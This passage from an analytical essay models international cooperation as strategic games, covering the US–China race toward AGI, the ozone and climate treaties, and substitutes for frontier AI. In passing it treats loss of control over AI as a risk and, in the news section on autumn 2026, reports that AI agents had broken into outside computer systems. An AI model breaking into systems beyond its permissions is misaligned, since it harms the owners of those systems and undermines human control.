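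Technology and treaties are partly linked causes, however. Chander argues that Paris convinced companies there would be a market for clean products, so they invested more and prices fell further. Kyoto may have had a similar effect. Germany and other European countries began paying for large amounts of expensive solar power in the 2000s, when they had Kyoto limits to meet, and their orders helped manufacturers bring the price down. They also had domestic reasons for those subsidies, including a strong Green movement and hopes of building a new industry, so only some of the credit can go to the treaty.

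## Which game the AI race is said to be

For nuclear, ozone and climate cooperation, scholars could check their choice of game against what governments eventually did. The competition to build advanced AI is still under way, so analysts have to assume the payoffs and work out how the players would act. They usually model it as a contest between the United States and China to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means, roughly, a system that can do most or all of the mental work people do, and ASI means one that far outperforms people at nearly all of it. Analysts disagree about which game fits mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous a race would be and what holding back would involve.

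### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other will receive a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or war between great powers.

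To make the payoffs easier to compare, let *m* be the average of *A* and *B*, and let *h* be the value of a head start, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| T: accelerates alone | *m* + *h* − *c* |
| R: both keep to the baseline | *m* |
| P: both accelerate | *m* − *c* |
| S: keeps to the baseline alone | *m* − *h* − *c* |

If the head start outweighs the danger (*h* > *c*), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger outweighs the head start, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In an invented example where *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, the head start is worth 2, so a danger of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a danger of 4 gives an assurance game.

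With these payoffs, the earlier formula for the trust that restraint requires in the assurance game reduces to *h*/*c*. If the danger is 4, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the danger is 2.1, it needs to be 95 per cent sure. A danger just high enough to make the race an assurance game therefore changes little, because the two countries would still race unless each was almost certain that the other would hold back.

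Some of the model's results follow directly from its assumptions. Each country is better off by exactly *c* when both hold back than when both accelerate, so deadlock cannot occur as long as speed adds any danger. Under the model's assumptions, a second racer adds no danger, so a country whose rival has accelerated gains no safety by holding back and only loses its chance of winning. Joint acceleration is therefore stable however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. It would also change if a country could let its rival pay for the research and then copy the result, which would bring *B* closer to *A* and shrink the head start.

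Under restraint in this model, one of the two countries still builds AGI, but more carefully, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A government that would accept those terms might still refuse to stop altogether, so we can infer little from the label about proposals for a halt.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so repetition might sustain restraint, as in models of the nuclear arms race. But the game ends when AGI arrives. In the repeated version of the RAND model, each round has a probability *n* of passing without AGI, in which case each country earns an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. This return is *C* if both keep to the baseline, *D* if both accelerate and *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

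If each country chooses one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

(*h* − *c*) × (1 − *n*)/*n* < *C* − *F*.

Suppose accelerating alone earns 0.2 more per round than joint restraint, perhaps because the faster country sells better products. If *n* is 0.9, restraint is stable only if the danger exceeds the head start by more than 1.8. If *n* is 0.95, which puts AGI further off, the danger must exceed it by more than 3.8. A country that thinks the final stage is too dangerous to be worth winning may therefore still race for commercial reasons. Abraham and colleagues list distant AGI among the conditions that make restraint easier, but in this version of the game this holds only if joint restraint earns more than accelerating alone in the meantime.

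The countries could instead agree that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. Under this threat, distant AGI does help, provided that joint restraint benefits each country more per round than joint acceleration, because a country that cheats loses the larger benefit for many rounds. Retaliation deters least when AGI seems closest, because the cheat may win before its rival can respond. Oye made the same exception for a surprise attack that destroys the victim's ability to retaliate. With invented values of 3 for the head start, 2 for the danger, 1 for *C*, 0.5 for *D* and 2 for *F*, the agreement holds if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round and collapses at 70 per cent.

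### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build ASI would endanger even the state that won it. They reach this conclusion from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which they accept for the sake of argument. These are that the first state to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

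One danger is that the race leads to war. A state that expects its rival's ASI to leave it defenceless has good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might refrain if it did not know about the project, did not grasp its importance or thought it could still win, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Another danger is losing control of the system. Only a very rapid jump in ability would give one state a decisive advantage before others caught up, and such a jump would leave little time to develop methods of control. A third danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it to seize power at home, so the United States might lose its democracy, which it had entered the race to protect.

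Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

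In another, less reassuring example from the same paper, the American government is about to build ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. As in the first example, the government would hold back if it were certain that its rival would too, but it needs far more trust because it would lose so much if it were wrong.

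The paper's argument for optimism is that the trust required falls as the gap between the payoffs from joint restraint and joint racing widens. This is right if S, the payoff to a state that holds back while the other races, stays fixed. But the assumption that ASI gives a decisive advantage makes S about as bad as it can be, which raises the trust required. Because this assumption makes misplaced trust disastrous as well as making racing dangerous, it does not by itself show that states can easily avoid a race.

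*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether ASI or AGI would give anyone such an advantage. Fearon, one of the contributors, doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block its retaliation. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and states would be less tempted to race and less afraid of being left behind. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was close to a decisive advantage might still attack.

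Kreps questions whether speed adds to the danger. She thinks the riskiest time may be a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks fierce competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. In the RAND model, this is a disagreement about *c*. If *c* were zero, the two countries would gain nothing from joint restraint. If it were negative, both would prefer to race, and the game would be deadlock. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative value implausible. Kreps's argument is mainly about the risk of war, so it doesn't show that *c* is negative overall, but it does show that the sign of *c* is an assumption.

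### A stag hunt over shared gains

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, see AI as a stag hunt for a more optimistic reason. In their version, cooperation helps prevent shared disasters, such as an escalation that starts because each side overestimates the threat from the other. It also brings commercial gains from developing AI together. They reject the word "race" because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it at the same time.

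Babic and Wong argue that cooperation produces more than separate efforts, but this is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does not show that the AI race is a stag hunt. A stag hunt also requires that nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and their own examples cast doubt on that. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, excluded users in China, while the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. American users can therefore use both. This is better for them than if both companies shared, but only if excluding users in China also keeps OpenAI's technology from competitors. DeepSeek presumably publishes its models because doing so helps its own business, so its openness is not evidence of trust.

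Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players and is harder to escape than the nuclear arms race. The argument is weak evidence that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because one of its five conditions, that each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, is the point in dispute. Dasdan's main test is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The two armies were already fighting and had little restraint to preserve, so their conduct is a poor guide to how states at peace would behave. The paper is also a preliminary draft, written with help from AI systems.

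### How belief about danger changes the label

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and whether a second racer makes that more likely. An invented example with two countries shows how much these beliefs matter. Joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, winning a race is worth 10, losing it is worth −8, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to each. Unless there is a catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

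Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 with one racer and 0.2 with two. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If both race, each averages 1 when there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20, or −3.2. Holding back while the other races is worth 0.9 × (−8) − 0.1 × 20, or −9.2. The table repeats the calculation for two higher levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer, with two | T | R | P | S | Game |
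|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 7 | 4 | −3.2 | −9.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30%, 40% | 1 | 4 | −7.4 | −11.6 | Assurance game |
| 60%, 80% | −8 | 4 | −15.8 | −15.2 | Harmony |

The prisoner's dilemma ends when the risk of disaster from a lone racer passes 20 per cent, because winning is then no longer worth the risk. This threshold depends on how a government values victory and disaster. If joint restraint were worth nothing and disaster were as bad as victory was good, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If disaster were nine times as bad, it would be 10 per cent. A government can therefore prefer joint restraint even if it thinks disaster unlikely, provided it thinks disaster would be much worse than victory would be good.

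Fear of losing features heavily in arguments for racing, but it does not affect this boundary, because neither R nor T includes a defeat. It does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. In the middle row, a country should hold back if it is at least 58 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing were worth −16 instead of −8, it would have to be 71 per cent sure. A government that dreads its rival's victory may therefore race even in an assurance game.

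In the last row, restraint is best whatever the rival does, but only because a second racer adds danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 60 per cent with either one racer or two, joint racing would be worth −11.6 and holding back alone would still be worth −15.2, so the game would again be an assurance game. This is why harmony does not appear in the RAND model at any positive level of danger.

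The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington believes the first row and Beijing the second, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too. Reassuring Washington about Chinese intentions would not help, because distrust is not its reason for racing. Or both may believe the second row while each thinks the other believes the first. This is a version of Plous's perceptual dilemma, and better information about each other's views could end it. Public warnings would be poor evidence of those views, though, because a country that was behind would have a reason to issue them whatever it believed, to make its rival worry about safety and slow down.

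A government's confidence in winning also affects which game it faces. Suppose a government is certain that it will win even if both countries race, and puts the risk of catastrophe from two racers at 15 per cent. It expects 5.5 from joint racing and 4 from joint restraint, so for that government the game is deadlock. Models with two identical countries leave this case out.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

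In late September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House statement that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The governments also planned a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

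Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as agents had broken into outside systems that summer. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow. He said China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

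By November the dialogue had a broader agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the two countries also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said they were still setting up the warning channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding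 would work.

The US and China kept competing over AI throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy. Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

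All of this fits several games. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma would hold talks but accept no burdensome limits, because neither could trust the other to keep them. In an assurance game they might start the same way, taking small steps to learn whether the other side was serious. In deadlock, talks would reassure the public while governments gave up nothing. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he values victory highly, but we can't tell from it whether he would prefer a race to a verified agreement that held both countries back.

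The understanding on military decisions probably reflects harmony for now. Few governments want software to start a war, whatever their rivals do, so they give up little by keeping humans in charge. This could change if AI-controlled forces reacted so much faster that a country with human commanders expected to lose. Both governments would then have a reason to break the understanding.

The warning channel may even make restraint harder to achieve. If it makes accidents less likely to lead to war, it lowers the danger *c* without slowing anyone down. In the RAND model, this makes accelerating alone more attractive relative to joint restraint, and it could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that are going to race anyway are still better off with the channel, but its existence would not show that the race had become easier to stop.

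A better test would be a verifiable offer to give up something valuable if the other side did the same, like the European Union's conditional emissions pledge. As in the nuclear case, a refusal would suggest deadlock, and secret cheating after the offer was accepted would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. The steps of autumn 2026 included no such offer.

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Many proposals for managing this competition borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power and sorts them into four groups.

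One group of works covers the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists knew that an atomic bomb might be possible and some tried to prevent or control it. A second group covers strategy between rival powers. One work in this group adapts mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. A third group covers international institutions, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The newest group draws ideas about safety rules, accident reporting and liability within a single country from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

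Scholars in this literature mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, although there may be an arms race over its military uses. Some scholars therefore combine nuclear models with other models. Hatz describes one such combination by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which adds features of a patent race to the security dilemma. In that model, rivals are especially dangerous when closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the total risk by encouraging them to release immature systems sooner.

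The usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons rest on several differences. Software is harder to detect than uranium or missiles. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. AI also changes faster than treaties do, and its military and civilian uses overlap. Some critics add that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell which of its outcomes were luck.

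Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Analysts can use it to find a vocabulary for deterrence and stability and to learn which approaches failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that a nuclear policy would work for AI. The review also probably makes the comparison look more fruitful than it is, because it left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations. It covered only publications in English, so it provides little evidence of how Chinese scholars see the matter.

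In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a freeze on AI development in a similar way if it came while the United States was ahead. Joint restraint would then be worth less to China than to the United States, and China might prefer to race even if it took the danger just as seriously. The symmetrical models rule this out by giving both countries the same payoff for holding back.

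Another objection is that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI. Several of the reviewed works contrast this with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power was beyond doubt after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Yet even after Hiroshima, the two superpowers took more than twenty years to limit their missiles.

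## The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes

Governments can agree that something is dangerous and still refuse to give it up because of the cost. Barrett counts modest substitution costs among the conditions that made ozone an unusually easy problem. Most replacements for CFCs came after the Montreal Protocol, and partly because of it, contrary to the popular claim that the treaty worked because chemical companies already had them. The ozone case therefore doesn't support waiting for safer AI technology before signing a treaty.

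### What a substitute does to the payoffs

A substitute raises the payoffs from restraint, R and S, and leaves T and P unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (4, 3, 2 and 1), a substitute worth 0.5 raises R to 3.5 and S to 1.5. Defection still gives the higher payoff in a single round, but the temptation to defect, T − R, falls from 1 to 0.5. A player who defects permanently against tit-for-tat now gains 0.5 once and loses 1.5 in every later round. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a player who gives the next round at least a quarter of the weight of the present one, compared with half without the substitute. If the substitute is worth more than 1, R exceeds T and S exceeds P, so each player does better by choosing restraint whatever the other does.

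The example assumes that the substitute harms nobody and that a player who adopts it gives up the original. Most replacements for CFCs came close to meeting both conditions, but replacements for missiles and AI models often do not.

### What replaced CFCs

CFCs had many uses, and no single product replaced them all. The table draws mainly on *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) and on a list of household products in EPA's *Progress in Ozone Protection* (2007). HCFCs and HFCs are close chemical relatives of CFCs in which hydrogen replaces some or all of the chlorine, the element that destroys ozone.

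| Use | Main replacements |
|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps, sticks and roll-ons |
| Foam food packaging | An HCFC as a stopgap, then hydrocarbons |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaning, or soldering that needs no cleaning afterwards |
| Car air conditioning | Recycled CFCs, then an HFC called HFC-134a |
| Refrigerators and building air conditioning | HCFCs and HFCs |
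| Fire protection (halons) | Water sprinklers, and an end to releasing halon in tests and training |

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans. In the mid-1970s hairsprays, deodorants and similar products caused about half the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched voluntarily. Yet most of Europe kept using CFCs in these products, which still made up more than a third of global use in 1987. CFC makers had assured their customers that the ozone layer was safe. Even a substitute that saves money therefore doesn't guarantee restraint.

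Other uses looked much harder to replace, but engineers often found solutions that didn't require a new chemical. Tests and training had caused 90 per cent of halon emissions, so fire services could cut most of them by changing how they tested and trained. For computer rooms, keeping copies of the data elsewhere turned out to be more important than having halon. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of the former uses had moved to HFCs and similar chemicals. Companies had met the rest by using other methods, preventing leaks, or doing without.

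### Forecasts and what happened

Early forecasts mostly missed these possibilities. In 1979, a RAND study put the largest cut in American CFC use feasible at any price at 25 per cent, and a US National Academy of Sciences study put it at 50 per cent. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* points out that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to dispute industry's claims. In 1987 a group of experts working with the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which were then priced at $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

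*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs with costs calculated from later market prices. Estimates published in May 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, but slightly too low for CFC-113, the solvent used on circuit boards. Estimates from August 1988, a year after the treaty, were too low, so analysts seem to have overcorrected for their earlier pessimism.

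Forecasts of the cost of regulation have a mixed record. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) checked 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found total costs overestimated for 12 and underestimated for 6. These results don't support an argument published in The American Prospect that forecasters nearly always overstate costs because they ignore innovation. Some of the overestimates arose because the rules cut pollution by less than planned, not because innovation lowered the cost of compliance.

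### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

Ted Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of ozone protection, traced the search for CFC substitutes in Grist (2011). Chemists identified plausible replacements soon after CFCs came under suspicion in 1974. In 1979 DuPont, the largest CFC maker, reported that the replacements could work in principle but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. The United States was then considering wider limits on CFCs. When that threat receded, DuPont and its competitors stopped the research within a year. In 1986 the EPA asked DuPont what it knew about alternatives, and the company gave the same answer as in 1979 because it had done no further research.

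By then regulation looked likely again, and the companies restarted their programmes. They had made no major breakthrough when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, or when DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Company officials said they hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. They still had to test the chemicals for toxicity and build the factories. Parson dates the main advances from early 1988.

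Dialogue Earth, by contrast, holds that available technology made the treaty possible. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. These facts are compatible with Parson's account, because a patented process does not guarantee a safe refrigerant that works in existing equipment at a tolerable price. DuPont may also have hoped for a more profitable market, as *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues, but it would not have had that market without regulation.

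*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested the two accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 possible replacements. Before 1987 there were few of either, and the number of patents was flat. Both counts then rose steeply. To rule out a general boom in chemical research, Dugoua compared these chemicals with industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone. By one method the treaty raised patenting by almost 400 per cent, and by another, about 135 per cent. The lower figure is probably safer, because the first method counts a patent several times if it names several of the chemicals. Patenting built up gradually after the treaty was signed and was clearly higher only from 1989. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as it was signed.

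These figures cover everything that followed the signing, including later amendments and national laws. Public alarm about the ozone hole grew in the same years, although Dugoua found a similar rise in research on chemicals that consumers never encounter. It is fairly clear that the prospect of regulation led to the research, but less clear how much of the credit belongs to the treaty and how much to laws that some governments might have passed anyway.

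A treaty can change the payoffs from later steps. Suppose a government values each half of a CFC phase-out at 10. It expects the first half to cost 4, because companies can begin by recycling and fixing leaks, and the second half to cost 15. It will sign a treaty that covers only the first half. If the treaty leads companies to do research that lowers the cost of the second half to 8, the government will agree to the rest a few years later. If it had waited for better technology before signing, the companies would have had little reason to do the research. Dugoua describes the Protocol as a series of modest but binding steps, each of which made the next cheaper.

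The limits had to be credible, because companies invest in a replacement only if they expect the original to become expensive or illegal. The ban on trade with countries outside the treaty helped persuade them that it would. Companies also need to know that somebody will buy the replacement. Car makers announced jointly that they would use HFC-134a as soon as it was available, before it had full regulatory approval or anyone made it commercially. The chemical companies could then build plants sooner than the treaty required.

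Governments also had to learn that costs had fallen, and the people who knew worked for the companies facing regulation. From 1988 the Protocol's technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and grouped them by type of use, so that competitors could challenge each other's claims. At first it excluded the CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted. The panel often reported that deeper and faster cuts were possible, and it usually proved right or a little cautious. Industry had given the 1979 studies little help, but once the treaty required a 50 per cent cut, the companies that used CFCs needed to know for themselves what cuts were possible.

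### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Some replacements caused new problems. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and the parties added them to the treaty in 1992. HFCs do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were a nearly perfect substitute for a government that cared only about ozone, but the warming they caused became a problem for a different treaty.

Climate policy then gave some companies a reason to make more HCFCs. Factories that produce a common HCFC refrigerant also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and under the Kyoto Protocol those in developing countries could earn emissions credits by destroying it. Making more refrigerant gave them more HFC-23 to destroy, and Barrett cites calculations by Michael Wara that a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Paying directly for the equipment to destroy the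 gas would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut the use of HFCs. The Kigali Amendment was the protocol's first amendment to rest entirely on benefits to the climate. It requires developed countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut theirs by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut by 85 per cent. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 countries had ratified it by 2025. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom took part in this work, trace the amendment to a 2009 study of how much warming HFCs would cause if their use kept growing.

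Governments could agree to this partly because refrigerants with much less effect on the climate, such as propane, carbon dioxide and a newer family called HFOs, already worked in many kinds of equipment. Governments also had a treaty with its own fund and expert panels. Still, the correction came 29 years after the agreement that created the market for HFCs. Another may follow, because some HFOs break down into an acid that persists in water, and scientists disagree about how much harm it does.

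### Clean energy

The price of clean energy has fallen much further than negotiators at Kyoto expected. The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025), in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90 per cent lower than in 2010, and from new onshore wind farms at 3.4 cents, about 70 per cent lower. In BloombergNEF's battery survey of December 2025, lithium-ion packs cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour, 8 per cent less than a year earlier. In 2010 they cost more than $1,000.

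Power stations produce about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and road vehicles about a tenth, so clean technology now competes on price for roughly a third of emissions. That estimate is generous, because a new solar plant may be cheaper than a new coal plant but more expensive than running an old one that is already paid for. Solar power is also worth less on winter evenings, and high interest rates in poor countries raise the price of anything that needs a large upfront payment. The remaining emissions come largely from steel, cement and aviation, where clean alternatives still cost more, and from heating and farming. Nobody has a cheap way to stop cattle and rice fields from producing methane.

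For the cheap third, a country may gain by cutting alone, so the game is close to harmony. A treaty matters more for the rest. Harstad shows that clean technology can also help countries keep their promises, because a country with plenty of wind farms gains less by going back to coal. The best agreement may therefore require members to invest more in clean energy than they otherwise would, and to limit investment in oil drilling. But if members punish a cheat by burning more fuel themselves, a country with plenty of clean energy has little reason to carry out the punishment. So when countries are more tempted to skimp on investment than to exceed their emissions limits, the best treaty in his model may hold investment down to keep the threat believable.

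### Green subsidies as a way to coordinate

Governments have often paid for clean energy for reasons that have little to do with the climate, such as creating factory jobs. In 2022 the US Inflation Reduction Act set aside about $369 billion for green subsidies, many of them limited to goods made in North America. European governments objected that the law would draw companies away from Europe. In *Greener Thy Neighbor?*, Deojain and Lindequist (2024) argue that this kind of protectionism can help countries coordinate on cutting emissions.

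A small example based on their model shows how. Switching to clean energy costs a country 4.5. If one of two countries switches, both gain 3, and if both switch, each gains 7. If a country that switches also favours its own manufacturers, it takes business worth 1 from a country that doesn't switch. If both switch and favour their own manufacturers, the transfers cancel out, but each country loses some value by making goods in a less efficient place.

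| Outcome for one country | No protectionism | Protectionism, waste of 0.2 | Protectionism, waste of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: only the other switches | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| R: both switch | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| P: neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S: switches alone | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

If protectionist subsidies cause little waste, they turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because a country that stays with fossil fuels now loses business. The subsidies penalise that country without needing a treaty to authorise the penalty. Each country would still need to be 70 per cent sure that the other will switch for switching to be worthwhile. If the business at stake is large enough compared with the waste, a country gains by switching even if the other does not.

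Protectionism does the most harm when the expected waste is moderate, because of the serious risk that only one country will switch, or that both will switch at a cost that cancels much of the benefit. Deojain and Lindequist suggest that the World Trade Organization should limit such subsidies without banning them. More precise information about the waste could even do harm by encouraging countries to coordinate on wasteful policies.

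The assurance game assumes that the second country's switch does more good than the first's (4 against 3 in the example), as it might near a climate threshold. If both did equal good, a lower cost of switching would take the countries directly from the prisoner's dilemma to harmony. Subsidies also depend on domestic politics. In July 2025 Congress voted to end or phase out many of the American ones, and a foreign government that had switched because of them would have misjudged its partner. Tariffs on imported solar panels and batteries, which often accompany the subsidies, make the substitute more expensive.

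### When one weapon replaces another

An arms control treaty can have little effect if each side can replace the banned weapon with a permitted one. Suppose a missile is worth 3 units to its owner and does 5 units of harm to the rival. If both sides give it up and build nothing else, each is better off by 2. Now suppose each can instead build a permitted weapon that is worth 2.5 units and does 4.4 units of harm. Each side then loses only 0.5 by replacing its own missile, so both will sign readily. But the harm each suffers falls by only 0.6, so the treaty leaves each better off by only 0.1.

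The move from more launchers to more warheads per launcher after SALT I fits this pattern. So does the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States carried out about two thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. Underground tests spared people most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed them, so for public health they were a good substitute. But they also let both superpowers keep developing warheads, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

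Whether a substitute helps thus depends on whether the harm or threat a treaty targets is a side effect of the product or its purpose. CFC users wanted refrigeration and clean circuit boards, which a substitute could provide without damaging the ozone layer. A government that buys a missile usually wants to frighten a rival, so an effective substitute would have to be frightening too.

### Substitutes for frontier AI

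A substitute for frontier training would have to provide most of what governments and companies want from more capable models, with much less of the danger. Existing models are the simplest candidate. Businesses take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so much of the benefit of these models is probably still to come. But a freeze on training would not hold their abilities constant, because developers can get more from a model by letting it compute for longer, giving it better tools or running many copies together. Developers could shift their effort from training to these methods, as countries in the nuclear arms race once shifted theirs from launchers to warheads.

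Narrow systems do one kind of task. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, has greatly helped biologists but cannot run a business or break into a computer. Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* for building powerful narrow tools while refusing to build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Narrow tools suit science and medicine better than office work, where customers pay for a system because it can do many things. Some narrow tools are also dangerous, since software that designs useful proteins might help somebody design a toxin.

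*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious alternative called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Researchers could use it to speed up science and to judge whether an action proposed by another AI system was too risky. If it worked as intended, it might match frontier models in research without the danger of a system pursuing its own aims. But a user could turn it into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and having ordinary software carry out the answer.

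One argument for these substitutes is that many of the benefits people hope for from AI, such as new medicines, better materials and less tedious work, don't require a system that acts alone or one country to be ahead of another. A cure is worth as much to patients if a rival country has it too.

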